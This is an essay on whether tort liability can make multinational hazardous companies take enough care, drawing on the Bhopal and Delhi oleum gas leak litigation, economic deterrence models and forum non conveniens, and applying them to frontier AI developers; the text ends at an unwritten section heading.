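# Can tort liability discipline a multinational hazardous enterprise? Bhopal, the Oleum gas case and frontier AI

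## The Bhopal and Delhi gas leaks and the terms of the question

On the night of 2–3 December 1984, poisonous gas leaked from a pesticide plant in the central Indian city of Bhopal, killing thousands of people and injuring several hundred thousand. The victims' lawyers sued the American company that held most of the shares in the plant's owner. They relied on tort law, which lets injured people sue for money over civil wrongs other than breaches of contract. Courts in India and the United States have dealt with the consequences ever since. A far smaller leak in Delhi a year later led India's Supreme Court to adopt a much harsher rule for companies that do dangerous work.

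The same problem now arises for artificial intelligence. A few companies, most of them American, train systems that people use all over the world, and a serious failure could hurt people far from the company's home courts.

### The leak at Bhopal

Union Carbide India Limited (UCIL) made the pesticides Sevin and Temik in the northern part of Bhopal. Both are made with methyl isocyanate, a highly toxic liquid that boils at about 39°C and so turns easily to gas. On the night of the disaster, water got into a storage tank, reacted with the methyl isocyanate and heated it until the pressure forced the gas into the air. Krishnan (2020), in *Bhopal in the Federal Courts*, says about 32 tons escaped; the Supreme Court Observer's *Additional Compensation for Bhopal Gas Tragedy Victims* gives 42 tonnes. Squatters lived in huts right against the plant's south side. Keenan (1986), the New York judge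 who first handled the lawsuits, wrote in *In re Union Carbide Corporation Gas Plant Disaster* that wind from the northwest carried the gas over the huts and into the most crowded parts of the city. Cold weather trapped the fumes there.

Critics of the company allege that every safeguard that could have contained the leak was out of action or too weak. The refrigeration unit that should have cooled the tank had been off for months. The scrubber, which should have neutralised escaping gas with caustic soda, was on standby, and the flare tower, which should have burned off the rest, was out of service for repairs. They say water got into the tank through careless pipe-washing. Union Carbide Corporation (UCC), the American company, maintains that a disgruntled worker deliberately put it there. No civil court has decided between the two accounts, because the compensation suit was settled before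 trial.

UCC was UCIL's parent company, meaning that it controlled UCIL, its subsidiary, through its shares. UCC held 50.9% of UCIL, so it could outvote all the other shareholders combined. According to the American appeals court that reviewed Keenan's ruling in 1987, the Indian government held another 22% and about 23,500 Indian citizens held the rest. The government was in an odd position because it owned shares in UCIL and had asked for and approved the making of these pesticides at Bhopal, yet within months of the leak it was suing UCC on the victims' behalf.

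### The dead and the injured

There is no agreed count of the dead and injured. Keenan, writing seventeen months after the leak, reported estimates of up to 2,100 deaths and more than 200,000 injuries. By 1988 the Indian government counted 2,660 dead and 30,000 to 40,000 seriously injured, and in 1989 the Supreme Court assumed about 3,000 deaths when it approved the settlement. In its 2010 petition for more money, the government put deaths at 5,295, cases of temporary disability at 35,455 and minor injuries at 527,894, as the Supreme Court of India recounted in *Union of India & Ors. versus M/s. Union Carbide Corporation & Ors* (2023). The figure for minor injuries was more than ten times the 50,000 the Court had assumed in 1989. UCC replied that the government had itself chosen to widen the category. Official records show 568,292 injured in all, according to Chemistry World's *Indian supreme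 court ruling effectively ends Bhopal compensation claims from Dow*.

Unofficial estimates of the dead are much higher than the official 5,295, which counts death cases in the compensation process and is probably best read as a minimum. Krishnan gives a range from roughly 5,200 to between 15,000 and 25,000. In 2004, Amnesty International estimated that more than 7,000 people died within days and another 15,000 over the following two decades. These later deaths account for most of the gap between the official and unofficial figures.

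### The leak at Delhi

Oleum is concentrated sulphuric acid with sulphur trioxide dissolved in it, and it gives off a choking acid mist when it escapes. On 4 December 1985 the structure under an oleum tank collapsed at Shriram Foods and Fertiliser Industries, a 76-acre chemical complex in a crowded part of Delhi, and the tank burst. Two days later a pipe joint leaked a smaller amount. Several people fell ill, and an advocate who practised at the city's Tis Hazari courts reportedly died.

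This was a minor accident compared with Bhopal the previous December, and in most countries it would have gone to a local court. It reached the Supreme Court quickly because a case about Shriram was already there. M. C. Mehta, a lawyer and environmental activist, had petitioned for the closure of the complex as a danger to its neighbours, and InforMEA, a United Nations portal for environmental law, records that the gas escaped while his petition was pending. (The summary by the human rights network ESCR-Net, *M.C. Mehta and Anr. v. Union of India & Ors*, says he filed only after the leak.) Article 32 of the Constitution lets people take a violation of fundamental rights straight to the Supreme Court, and the practice of public interest litigation lets someone like Mehta do so on behalf of others. The judges had already sent experts to inspect Shriram's chlorine plant, and they took up the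 case again on 7 December, the day after the second leak. The Delhi Bar Association and the city's legal aid board then asked for compensation for the injured, so the dispute over closing the factory became one about who should pay for the accident.

Bhopal was the rest of the reason. Chief Justice Bhagwati (1986) wrote in *M. C. Mehta and Another Vs Union of India and Others* that since the leak of 1984, lawyers and judges had been "considerably exercised" over how to control hazardous companies and make them pay. About 200,000 people lived within three kilometres of the Shriram complex. The chlorine plant had run since 1949, and by his account neither the management nor the government had bothered about its dangers until Bhopal. A British consultant who visited in the summer of 1985 found "a worrying state of affairs". Shriram's management gave the authorities a written assurance about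 safety on 14 October, and the tank collapsed seven weeks later.

In February 1986 the Court let the chlorine plant reopen under strict conditions and passed the question of liability to a larger bench of five judges. That December the five judges announced that a hazardous enterprise is absolutely liable for the harm its accidents cause. By then the Indian government's suit against UCC had been before a court in Bhopal for three months.

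### The litigation, 1984–2023

Most of the dates below come from Keenan's opinion and the Supreme Court's 2023 order. A crore is ten million rupees. A curative petition is a last request to the Indian Supreme Court to reopen its final judgment.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2–3 December 1984 | Gas escapes from UCIL's plant at Bhopal |
| 7 December 1984 | American lawyers file the first suit against UCC, in West Virginia; 144 more follow in US federal courts |
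| 6 February 1985 | A judicial panel sends the American suits to the federal court in New York |
| 29 March 1985 | India's Parliament gives the government the exclusive right to represent the victims |
| 8 April 1985 | The Indian government sues UCC in New York |
| 4 and 6 December 1985 | Oleum escapes from the Shriram complex in Delhi |
| 17 February 1986 | India's Supreme Court lets Shriram's chlorine plant restart on conditions |
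| 12 May 1986 | Keenan dismisses the American suits in favour of the Indian courts (formal order 10 June) |
| September 1986 | The Indian government sues UCC in the Bhopal district court, for about $3.3 billion |
| 20 December 1986 | The Supreme Court announces absolute liability in the Delhi case |
| 14 January 1987 | The US appeals court upholds Keenan's dismissal, with changes |
| Late 1987 | Indian prosecutors charge UCC and its former chairman, Warren Anderson, with culpable homicide |
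| 17 December 1987 | The Bhopal judge orders UCC to deposit Rs 350 crore as interim compensation |
| 4 April 1988 | The Madhya Pradesh High Court cuts the deposit to Rs 250 crore |
| 14–15 February 1989 | The Supreme Court records a settlement of $470 million |
| 3 October 1991 | The Supreme Court upholds the settlement but allows criminal proceedings to resume |
| 1 February 1992 | The Bhopal court declares UCC an absconder |
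| 13 September 1996 | The Supreme Court reduces the charges against the Indian officials to causing death by negligence |
| 2000–2014 | Victims bring new suits in New York; Keenan dismisses them |
| 2001 | The Dow Chemical Company acquires UCC |
| July 2004 | The Supreme Court orders the distribution of about Rs 1,503 crore left in the settlement fund |
| 2007 | The Supreme Court refuses victims' groups a larger settlement |
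| 7 June 2010 | A Bhopal magistrate convicts UCIL and seven Indian officials |
| 3 December 2010 | The Indian government files a curative petition for more compensation |
| 14 March 2023 | The Supreme Court dismisses the curative petition |

The 2023 order ended the government's attempt to get more money from UCC, but other cases continue. In July 2025 victims' groups asked the Supreme Court to help people whom officials had wrongly listed as having minor or temporary injuries. Counsel said some of them had cancer or kidney failure. The Week's *1984 Bhopal gas tragedy SC refuses to entertain plea* (2025) reported that the Chief Justice questioned whether the judges had the expertise to categorise victims. The bench left the groups free to petition the state's High Court, which they did within weeks. Their petition states that 90% of the survivors who received special payments for cancer were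 recorded as having only minor or temporary injuries, according to the Free Press Journal's *Bhopal Gas Tragedy Victims' Injuries Misclassified, Says Organisations* (2025).

A separate case concerns the survivors' medical care. The Supreme Court moved it to the same High Court in August 2026 and asked for monthly hearings, the Free Press Journal's *Bhopal Gas Tragedy* (2026) reported. A special bench will take it up on 29 January, according to Rajput's *भोपाल गैस त्रासदी* (2026).

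The criminal cases have moved the most slowly. On 18 November 2026, according to the Free Press Journal, the High Court gave the Bhopal district judge 30 days to decide the convicted officials' appeal, which had been pending for 15 years. UCC has never stood trial. On 4 December 2026, a day after the 42nd anniversary of the leak, a campaign group argued in the Bhopal court that Dow must answer for UCC, which it bought. Dow replies that the court has no jurisdiction over it. The next hearing is on 20 January 2027, according to IANS's *BGIA challenges Dow Chemical's jurisdiction plea in Bhopal gas tragedy case* (2026).

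### The question

Compensation is money that a wrongdoer pays to make up for a victim's loss. Tort law awards it only after harm has happened, which lawyers call ex post liability. By contrast, a company has to meet licensing, inspection and safety requirements beforehand. Liability can still affect what a company does before a disaster, but only if its managers expect that a disaster would cost the company a lot of money, which gives them a reason to repair the refrigeration unit.

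Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. For these companies now, as for UCC in 1984, the question is whether the prospect of being sued can make a company take enough care when the harm would occur in another country.

In that sentence, "prospect" refers to the bill managers foresee while they are still deciding how much to spend on safety. A large payment that nobody expected may help the victims, but it cannot have prevented their injuries. The phrase "another country" marks the difference between the two Indian cases. In the Delhi case, the plant, the company, the victims and the judges were all in one city. At Bhopal, the victims and the wreckage were in India, while the parent company and most of its money were in the United States. UCIL's Indian assets came to only about Rs 100 crore, against a settlement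 worth some Rs 750 crore. The two cases therefore show what a court will demand of a hazardous company within its reach, and how much of that it can obtain when the parent company is abroad.

An AI model is hazardous in different ways from a tank of methyl isocyanate, which affects how far the Indian cases apply to AI.

- A plant stands in one place. UCC knew which city its subsidiary's gas could reach, and India had a factory on its soil to inspect, close or seize. People can use an AI model from almost anywhere over the internet, so the developer may have no building, staff or subsidiary in the country where the harm occurs.
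- Chemists knew that methyl isocyanate was deadly, and engineers knew how to store it. The dispute at Bhopal is over whether the people in charge used that knowledge. Developers often cannot tell before release everything that a model is able to do, which makes it harder to state what proper care would have been.
- UCIL's own staff ran the plant. A developer trains a model, but the person who puts it to a harmful use may be a customer or a criminal whom the developer has never met. UCC's sabotage story is the nearest thing to this at Bhopal, and even there the supposed culprit was a worker inside the gates. If the developer has published the model for anyone to download, it cannot switch off the copies.
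- The gas hurt people in one city, starting on one night, and hardly anyone doubted where it came from. A model could do its damage in small amounts across many countries, or through a chain of other people's decisions, and a victim might never learn that a model was involved.

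## When liability deters: the conditions

Since the early 1970s, economists and legal scholars have used a simple model to work out when the threat of damages makes people careful. It has only a few terms, and the lawyers in the Bhopal litigation disputed nearly all of them.

### The model

A company spends an amount x on care, which lowers the chance p(x) that it causes an accident in a given year. An accident does harm worth H. The yearly cost of the risk is the chance multiplied by the harm, so a 1% chance of a $10 billion disaster counts as $100 million. Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, takes the social goal to be the smallest possible total of care and expected harm:

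x + p(x)·H

Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, did much of the early work on this subject. In his model, each extra dollar of care prevents less harm than the one before, and past some point it prevents less than a dollar's worth. The best level of care therefore leaves some risk, so a disaster alone does not prove that the company was careless.

The company is interested in its own costs, which are:

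x + p(x)·q·min(D, A)

Here q is the chance that the company has to pay after an accident, D is the damages, and A is the assets that victims can reach. The term min(D, A) is the smaller of D and A, because victims cannot collect more than A. The two formulas are the same if the company is certain to pay, the damages equal the harm, and the assets cover the damages. A company that cares only about its own money will then choose the level of care that is best for society as a whole.

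This describes strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. The more common rule is negligence, under which it pays only if it took less care than a court considers reasonable. Shavell shows that either rule leads to the right amount of care when everything else works. Under negligence, though, judges have to work out what precautions the company should have taken and what it actually did, whereas under strict liability they need only measure the harm. Negligence also does little to limit how much of a dangerous activity a company carries out. A chemical firm that meets the standard of care pays nothing for the accidents that still happen, so liability gives it no reason to make less of the chemical.

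Liability matters most when the victims are strangers to the company. Customers who know that a product is dangerous will pay less for it, which gives the maker a reason to improve it even if nobody sues. Trout (2025), who works for a company that insures AI, reviews the later research in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* and comes to much the same view. The families in the huts beside the Bhopal plant were strangers, not customers. An AI developer can injure both customers, such as a user who follows a chatbot's bad advice, and strangers, such as someone whose bank is attacked by a criminal using the developer's model.

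### A worked example

Suppose a disaster would do $10 billion of harm, and a precaution costing $20 million a year would cut its yearly chance from 1% to 0.5%. The precaution would reduce expected harm from $100 million a year to $50 million. That reduction exceeds its cost, so the company ought to take it. Whether it does so under strict liability depends on how much of the $10 billion it expects to pay.

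| Situation | Expected payment if the disaster happens | What the precaution saves the company each year | Does it spend the $20 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full liability | $10 billion | $50 million | Yes |
| 30% chance of having to pay | $3 billion | $15 million | No |
| Only $3 billion in assets | $3 billion | $15 million | No |
| Cases settle at 5% of the harm | $500 million | $2.5 million | No |
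| All three at once | $150 million | $0.75 million | No |

In the last row the assets make no difference, because the settlement is well below them.

The company takes the precaution only if it expects the disaster to cost it at least $4 billion, since half a percent of $4 billion is $20 million. Liability can therefore work here even when it is well short of perfect, since a company that expected to pay for half the harm would still take the precaution. As liability weakens, the company drops the more expensive precautions first. If the same reduction in risk cost $45 million a year, it would still be worth having, but the company would drop it once the expected payment fell below $9 billion.

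A company can escape payment if the victims don't know who hurt them, or if a lawsuit would cost more than it would bring in. It can also escape because courts have traditionally made a defendant pay only if it more likely than not caused the harm. Shavell points out that if a company knows its probability of having caused the harm will always be below 50%, it never pays and so has no reason to reduce the risk. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung write in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (2024) that causation is likely to be a common difficulty in AI cases. UCC's chance of not paying depended instead on which court would take the case and whether that court had any power over the company.

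Damages can also fall short of the harm. Courts tend to value a death by the earnings the person would have had. Shavell notes that this deters too little because it produces low payments for children, whose earnings are many years off, and for the elderly. It also produces lower damages for a death in a poor city than for one in a rich city, so a company that expects to pay local rates has less reason to protect poor people. Judges sometimes limit a company's liability for very large harms because they think an "enormous" bill would be unfair, as van der Merwe and colleagues observe. Most claims also settle before judgment. The 5% in the table is invented. India settled with UCC for about 14% of the sum it had sued for, though the sum in a claim is not a measurement of harm.

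### Multiplying the damages

A standard remedy for a low chance of payment is to multiply the damages by 1/q, where q is the chance that the company has to pay. If the company in the example has a 30% chance of having to pay, the court awards $33.3 billion instead of $10 billion. The company's expected payment is then $10 billion again, the whole harm, so it takes the precaution. Damages above the victim's loss, which a court awards to punish or deter, are called punitive damages. Polinsky and Shavell (1998) argued in *Punitive Damages* that, for deterrence, courts should ordinarily award them only when the wrongdoer had a significant chance of escaping liability.

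This makes the multiplier mainly a remedy for hidden wrongs. In Shavell's example, a firm that dumps toxic waste at night should pay extra, while a firm that does harm in a noticeable way should pay only for the harm. Otherwise it will spend too much on precautions or give up something useful. The leak at Bhopal was about as noticeable as an accident can be, which seems to rule the multiplier out. But q covers every way of not paying. If a company can expect courts to turn foreign victims away, its q is low however visible the accident was, and the case for multiplying is the same. The trouble is that a court can multiply damages only in a case it has agreed to hear, and it would have to guess how many other courts would have refused. (The Delhi judgment tied damages to the size of the company, which is a different calculation.)

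The multiplier fails when the company cannot pay the award. A court can order a company with $3 billion to pay $33.3 billion, but it will collect only $3 billion. With a 30% chance of having to pay, the company expects to lose $900 million, and the precaution saves it only $4.5 million a year. Even a company with $10 billion, enough to pay for all the harm, would save only $15 million a year and would not take the precaution. Whatever the court awarded, a company would need about $13.3 billion before the precaution was worth taking.

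Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, argue for distinguishing the "disappearing defendant" from the "judgment proof injurer", terms that earlier writers had used as synonyms. A bigger award helps deter a defendant that often escapes liability, but it has no effect on one that has already lost everything it owns.

### Companies that cannot pay in full

A company is judgment-proof if it cannot pay the full damages a court could order. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyzes how such a company behaves. Someone with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 the same as a liability of $30,000, because he loses everything in both cases. Under strict liability, a company with few enough assets takes no care, and care rises as assets rise. Companies with too few assets also have an incentive to enter dangerous businesses that they would avoid if they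 had to bear the full cost. Shavell's example is an electricity company worth $100 million that builds a nuclear plant which could do billions of dollars of damage.

A company is judgment-proof if it cannot pay for the harm it causes, so even a very rich company can be judgment-proof against a catastrophe. Van der Merwe and colleagues argue that, for frontier AI, the threat of damages cannot give a company a financial reason to prevent the part of a harm that exceeds what the company is worth.

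A negligence rule reduces the problem, because a company that takes proper care owes nothing. If the company with $3 billion skips the $20 million precaution, it has a 1% chance each year of losing everything, which costs it $30 million a year on average. If it takes the precaution, it pays no damages even if the disaster happens, so the $20 million is worth spending. Under strict liability it would still have to pay for the disasters that the precaution failed to stop, and the $20 million would save it only $15 million. Strict liability can therefore produce less care than negligence, even though it is harder on the company in court. The advantage of negligence depends on judges knowing about the precaution and treating its absence as negligent, which is a lot to assume about a new technology.

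MacMinn's 2002 reply to Shavell, *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, ranks negligence and strict liability in the opposite order when care requires spending money. Shavell had assumed that it requires only effort. If an accident would bankrupt a company, its creditors would have taken the money it spent on safety anyway, so safety is slightly cheaper for it. This hardly matters when disasters are rare. In the example, it reduces the effective cost of a $20 million precaution by about $100,000, and the company with $3 billion still buys the precaution under negligence but not under strict liability.

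A more serious objection is that bankruptcy takes away the company's future profits as well as its present assets, as Evans and Gilpatric argued in 2017 in work that Trout discusses. If the owners of the $3 billion company expected more than another $1 billion in future profits, they would stand to lose over $4 billion and would pay for the precaution. But Evans and Gilpatric's model also predicts that a company more likely to fail through poor sales than through an accident will take even less care than Shavell's theory predicts, because spending money on safety makes it more likely that poor sales will bankrupt the company.

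Shavell's remedies include extending liability to whoever controls the wrongdoer, if they have money of their own. Courts can do this by piercing the corporate veil, the legal separation that normally keeps a parent company from answering for its subsidiary's debts. UCIL's Indian assets were far smaller than the 1989 settlement, so if the victims could reach only UCIL, liability beyond those assets would not have affected anyone's decisions. Governments can also require a company to hold a minimum amount of assets or buy insurance. Shavell thinks a minimum asset requirement is imprecise, because it shuts out firms that could easily pay for the average harm they cause.

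### Liability or regulation

If liability can fail in these ways, a government might prefer to set safety rules and enforce them before anyone is hurt. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell 1983, published in a journal in 1984) gives four tests for choosing between liability and regulation: whether the company or the government knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether it would be likely to escape a lawsuit, and which system costs more to run.

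Liability has an advantage over safety rules when the company knows more than the regulator about which precautions are worth their cost. An official has to know this to write a rule, whereas strict liability leaves the judgment to the company and makes it pay for the harm it causes. It is less clear which system costs less to run. Courts are needed only after an accident, whereas inspectors also have to visit plants that will never have one. But lawsuits are expensive. Shavell cites estimates that the liability system costs a dollar or more for every dollar that victims receive.

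In the model, A is the enterprise's ability to pay and q is the chance that it is sued. When either is low, the threat of damages weakens and the case for safety rules is stronger. Shavell concluded that liability suits everyday accidents, and that serious hazards to health or the environment need direct rules. A pesticide plant full of methyl isocyanate is clearly a serious hazard. Frontier AI is harder to classify. Developers know far more about their models than officials do, which favours liability, but they might be unable to pay for the harms that worry people most.

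In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, Shavell found that using both liability and regulation is generally best, because regulators know too little and liability alone deters too little. Van der Merwe and colleagues reach a similar view of AI. They would pick regulation if they had to choose, but they give tort law an "important, albeit subsidiary" role. Courts can judge a new kind of accident on its facts when the written rules are out of date. Van der Merwe and colleagues also expect companies to find it harder to win over many courts in many states than a single agency.

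Shavell also considers a tax on risk, equal to the harm a company can be expected to cause each year. The company with $3 billion could not pay $10 billion after a disaster, but it could pay this tax. The tax would be $100 million without the precaution and $50 million with it, so the company would take the precaution. Insurance premiums can work in a similar way. But to set the tax, the government has to know the chance of a disaster before one has happened, and nobody can yet estimate that with any confidence for a frontier model.

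### Managers and delay

The model treats a company as one person who both decides and pays. In practice managers decide how much to spend on safety, and after an accident they may lose their jobs and the value of their shares, but not $10 billion. Trout cites a large body of sociological research in which managers resist spending on safety when it cuts into profits. Managers often hold a post for only a few years, and investors look at the results every quarter. For example, a manager who expects to stay for five years saves the company $100 million if she skips the precaution, and there is a 95% chance that she leaves before any disaster. She may also underestimate the remaining 5%, since people often treat very small risks as zero.

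The threat of prison would reach her directly, and it does not depend on what the company owns. Shavell lists criminal liability among the remedies for that reason, although he notes that it is expensive. It is also hard to use across a border, as the stalled Indian charges against UCC show.

Delay also reduces what liability costs a company. A company that can earn 8% a year on its money needs to set aside only about $2.1 billion today to pay $10 billion in twenty years. With full liability but a twenty-year wait, the precaution in the example would save the company about $11 million a year, which is less than it costs, so the company would not take it. At 8%, the precaution breaks even if the wait is about twelve years. Courts can cancel the effect of delay by adding interest from the day of the accident, if the rate is high enough.

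Van der Merwe and colleagues write that several years, or even decades, can pass between the filing of a tort claim and the final judgment, and that the threat of a long lawsuit can itself make a company more careful. At Bhopal the delay was a fairly small part of the problem. UCC settled a little over four years after the leak. At a discount rate of 8%, that delay reduces the present value of a payment by about 28%, which would not be enough on its own to change the decision in the example.

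### The argument in six premises

A victim's claim has to get through several stages, and the chances multiply. Suppose the victims have a 70% chance of finding a court that will hear them. If they do, they have a 70% chance of reaching a company with money, and then a 70% chance of winning under the law that applies. Each step is more likely than not to succeed, yet the company has only about a 34% chance of having to pay, and it skips the precaution. The case for relying on liability to make a multinational careful therefore needs every one of these premises to be at least roughly true:

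1. A court will hear the victims' case.
2. The victims can reach the right company in the group, meaning one that controls the danger and has assets of its own.
3. The standard of liability fits the activity, so that a company which takes too little care will have to pay.
4. The damages, or the settlement that replaces them, match the harm.
5. The money to pay them exists, in the company's assets or in insurance.
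6. The people who run the company foresee all this in time to act on it, and have reason to care.

If all six hold, the company will take the precautions that cost less than the harm they prevent.

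## Dismissal from the company's home court

Victims of a multinational company have good reason to sue it where it is based, because the courts there have personal jurisdiction (power over that defendant) and can usually reach much of its money. UCC was a New York corporation with its headquarters in Danbury, Connecticut, so American judges could have tried the Bhopal case. They declined to under forum non conveniens (Latin for "inconvenient forum"), a doctrine that allows a court with jurisdiction to dismiss a case because a court elsewhere is better placed to hear it.

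### How a judge decides

The test comes from two US Supreme Court decisions. In *Gulf Oil v. Gilbert* (1947), a Virginia man whose warehouse had burned down sued in New York, and the Court let the New York judge dismiss the case. In *Piper Aircraft v. Reyno* (1981), a small plane built in Pennsylvania had crashed in Scotland, killing six Scots. Their families' representative sued in the United States because US law was more favourable, and the Court upheld a dismissal in favour of the Scottish courts.

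A judge first asks whether another country's court could take the case. The defendant must be open to suit there, and the court must be adequate, a standard that is easy to meet. It hardly matters that the victims would do worse under the other country's law, so long as they are not left with "no remedy at all". As Keenan explained in the Bhopal case, foreigners suing American companies usually do worse anywhere else, because few other countries offer civil juries, lawyers who work for a share of the winnings, and such wide powers to get documents and testimony from the other side before trial (discovery). If judges gave weight to those differences, they could rarely dismiss foreign cases, which would crowd the American courts.

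Once the judge is satisfied about the other court, she weighs the convenience of the two sides, which the Supreme Court called private interests. The factors include where the documents are, whether the court can compel witnesses to attend, what it would cost to bring them, and whether anyone needs to see the site. She then weighs public interests, such as congestion in her court, the burden on local jurors, each country's stake in the dispute, and the difficulty of applying foreign law.

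Judges normally give great weight to the plaintiff's choice of court because they presume that people who sue at home do so for convenience. Under *Piper*, they give foreign plaintiffs less deference because foreigners are less likely to have chosen an American court for that reason. An American injured by an American company's product therefore has a better chance of staying in court than a foreigner injured by the same product. An earlier appeals court, quoted by Keenan, called it "somewhat unusual" for a company to complain that its own home court is inconvenient, but upheld the dismissal anyway.

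The families in *Piper* also argued that an American trial would do more to deter American manufacturers. The Supreme Court replied that any extra deterrence was likely to be insignificant and did not justify the courts' time.

### India's case against its own courts

In New York, India argued that its own courts could not handle the Bhopal case, while UCC praised those courts. India's expert was Marc Galanter, a law professor at the University of Wisconsin who specialised in South Asia. UCC relied on N. A. Palkhivala, a former Indian ambassador to the United States, and J. B. Dadachanji. Both were senior advocates who had been admitted to practice in India for over forty years.

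Galanter said India had 10.5 judges per million people, against 107 in the United States. Hearings stopped and restarted, and the parties could appeal repeatedly before a trial ended. A search of India's main law reports from 1914 to 1965 had found only 613 tort cases, and he said India had no tort law on complex manufacturing. India also had no American-style class action, in which a few people sue on behalf of many. In discovery, victims could put written questions to UCC and inspect its documents, but they could not question outside witnesses before trial and could ask only for material that would itself be admissible.

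Keenan gave little weight to most of this. He found Galanter less persuasive than UCC's experts, partly because Galanter was not admitted to practice in India. He wrote that American courts had backlogs as well, and that Indian judges could draw on English precedents. Victims had already filed more than 4,000 suits in India, where the courts had waived their fees. He expected India to make special arrangements to limit delay. Parliament had already made the government the victims' sole representative, and the Supreme Court had sometimes told lower courts to hear urgent cases every day. One example given by UCC's expert Dadachanji was the Delhi gas leak case, in which the Supreme Court had ordered a lower court to hurry the claims. Seven months after Keenan ruled, that same case produced the rule of absolute liability.

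Galanter's warning about delay proved more accurate than Keenan's answer to it. The suit in Bhopal ran for 29 months without reaching a trial, and the parties spent much of that time fighting over an interim payment. A trial in New York might also have been slow, since Keenan expected translation alone to double its length.

### Where the evidence was

Keenan found that the private interests strongly favored hearing the case in India. He stressed that he was deciding only where the evidence was and was not assigning blame.

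UCC's evidence was mostly about how the plant ran. All the staff were Indian, and the last American had left in 1982. UCC said investigators would need to interview 193 employees. India's Central Bureau of Investigation had seized some 78,000 pages, of which more than 36,000 were records of the plant's operation. Some records were in Hindi. A New York court could not compel Indian engineers or shift workers to testify, but an Indian court could probably summon UCC's American staff, because they worked for a party to the case.

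India's lawyers focused on the plant's design. UCC had supplied the basic process design under a 1973 agreement, and they said it had sent at least nine technicians and a key engineer to see the project through. UCC replied that its design was only a starting point. The detailed work took about 80% of the hours in any such project, and at Bhopal a Bombay firm had done it with 55 to 60 engineers, under UCIL's supervision. Keenan also considered three safety audits of the plant by UCC employees, the last in May 1982. The 1982 team reported "major" concerns and the possibility of serious exposure for the staff, but he set the three audits aside as a very small fraction of the thousands carried out at Bhopal.

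That reasoning shows a weakness in weighing evidence by volume. A plant produces records every day, so most of the records will always be there. A decision at headquarters can matter more but may leave only a few memos. Edward Munoz, a former head of UCIL's pesticide division, swore that UCC had decided to store methyl isocyanate in large quantities despite his warning that only small amounts were safe. UCC's witness denied this and called him bitter about losing a job. Keenan left the conflict for a later stage, which the case never reached. For deterrence, the most important evidence concerns the people whose behaviour the law is trying to change, and some of them worked in Connecticut.

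UCC wanted Keenan to consider that the 200,000 victims were all in India, apart from about nine Americans. He resisted this argument, answering that a few representative victims could testify for the rest. Otherwise, he wrote, the more people a company hurt, the less likely they would be to be able to sue in the United States.

### The public interest

The public interest factors also favoured dismissal. Indian agencies had licensed the plant at every stage (the list of licences filled five pages), and a state inspector had apparently visited about two weeks before the leak. UCC said that the government had also restricted the use of foreign consultants and equipment. Keenan thought it would be "sadly paternalistic" for an American judge to decide whether India's safety rules were good enough or whether someone had broken them. India might weigh its need for pesticides against their dangers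 differently from the United States. He also expected Indian law to govern the case wherever a court heard it. The victims had sued in at least a dozen American states with different rules for choosing the law, but courts would apply Indian law under all three main approaches.

The victims' lawyers and a group of churches and campaigners warned of a double standard, in which American companies would face less liability for hurting people abroad than at home. Keenan acknowledged the "moral danger" but replied in a footnote that an Indian court might well order UCC to pay a great deal, which "would serve an identical deterrent function". He concluded that keeping the case would be "yet another example of imperialism" and that India's judges deserved the chance to "stand tall before the world".

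### The conditions, and what the appeals court did to them

Keenan dismissed the case on three conditions. UCC had to accept the jurisdiction of the Indian courts and give up any defence that the victims had sued too late. It had to pay any judgment those courts reached and upheld on appeal, provided they had met minimal standards of due process. And it had to submit to American-style discovery in India. Keenan imposed the last two conditions because he took seriously the objections that UCC might not honour an Indian judgment without another lawsuit and that Indian discovery might keep the victims from some of the evidence.

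In January 1987 the federal appeals court for New York, the Second Circuit, upheld the dismissal but kept only the first condition. Environmental Law Reporter's *In re Union Carbide Corp. Gas Plant Disaster at Bhopal, India* (1987), a digest of the ruling, sets out the reasons. The judges removed the duty to pay because they thought Keenan had wrongly assumed that the victims might need it, when New York already had a statute under which its courts generally recognised foreign money judgments. They also worried that readers might take his phrase about "minimal" due process to mean a weaker standard than American courts usually apply. They removed the discovery condition because it bound only UCC. India would have received American discovery while UCC was limited to Indian discovery, and they held that basic justice required equal access to evidence.

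UCC also asked the New York court to monitor the Indian proceedings and correct any abuses. The judges refused, because a court that dismisses a case on this ground has no further power over it. UCC could complain about unfairness if anyone later tried to enforce an Indian judgment in the United States.

By then India had changed its mind and wanted the case heard in its own courts, which made the dismissal easier to uphold. The victims' American lawyers argued that a transfer would endanger a $350 million settlement they were negotiating. The judges replied that the parties had never finalised the settlement and India firmly opposed it.

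Each ruling is easier to defend alone than the two are together. Keenan judged the Indian courts adequate, but imposed conditions on the dismissal to address two of their weaknesses. The Second Circuit struck those conditions and upheld the dismissal. It fairly objected that the discovery condition bound only the company, but it could have fixed this by allowing both sides American discovery if both agreed. Keenan had wanted to bind the victims too, but thought he had no authority to do so.

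### Critics and defenders

Krishnan argues that several of Keenan's assumptions lacked support in 1986 and have not held up since. His larger complaint is about the sixteen further procedural rulings Keenan made on Bhopal up to 2014. Some came in suits over UCC's failure to clean up the site, and the victims ultimately won none of the sixteen. A local rule let judges in the New York court take new cases related to old ones, so the later suits went to Keenan instead of to a judge chosen at random. The court tightened the rule in 2013 but exempted senior judges, and Keenan had been one since 1996. In Krishnan's account, the first dismissal therefore shaped the outcome for people who had not been party to it, and he thinks their evidence deserved a trial.

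The charge of imperialism is also easy to answer, because the Indian government itself had asked Keenan to keep the case. He refused that request to protect India's dignity. An American court could have held an American company to account for its decisions without ruling India.

The best defence of Keenan's decision is that much of the evidence was in Bhopal. Whatever the merits of UCC's design, the safety equipment was there, as were the people who knew its condition. If the case had depended on UCC's sabotage story, a New York jury would have had to judge it, and the court could not have compelled the workers who could confirm or refute it to testify. UCC had also accepted Indian jurisdiction without reservation, and Keenan could not know in May 1986 that the Indian case would settle before trial. Later events make his decision look worse, but the Indian government and courts were responsible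 for some of them.

Even so, the defence depends on his footnote about deterrence. Dismissal preserves deterrence only if the other court is about as likely as the home court to make the company pay, and would make it pay about as much.

### The Tumbler Ridge lawsuits

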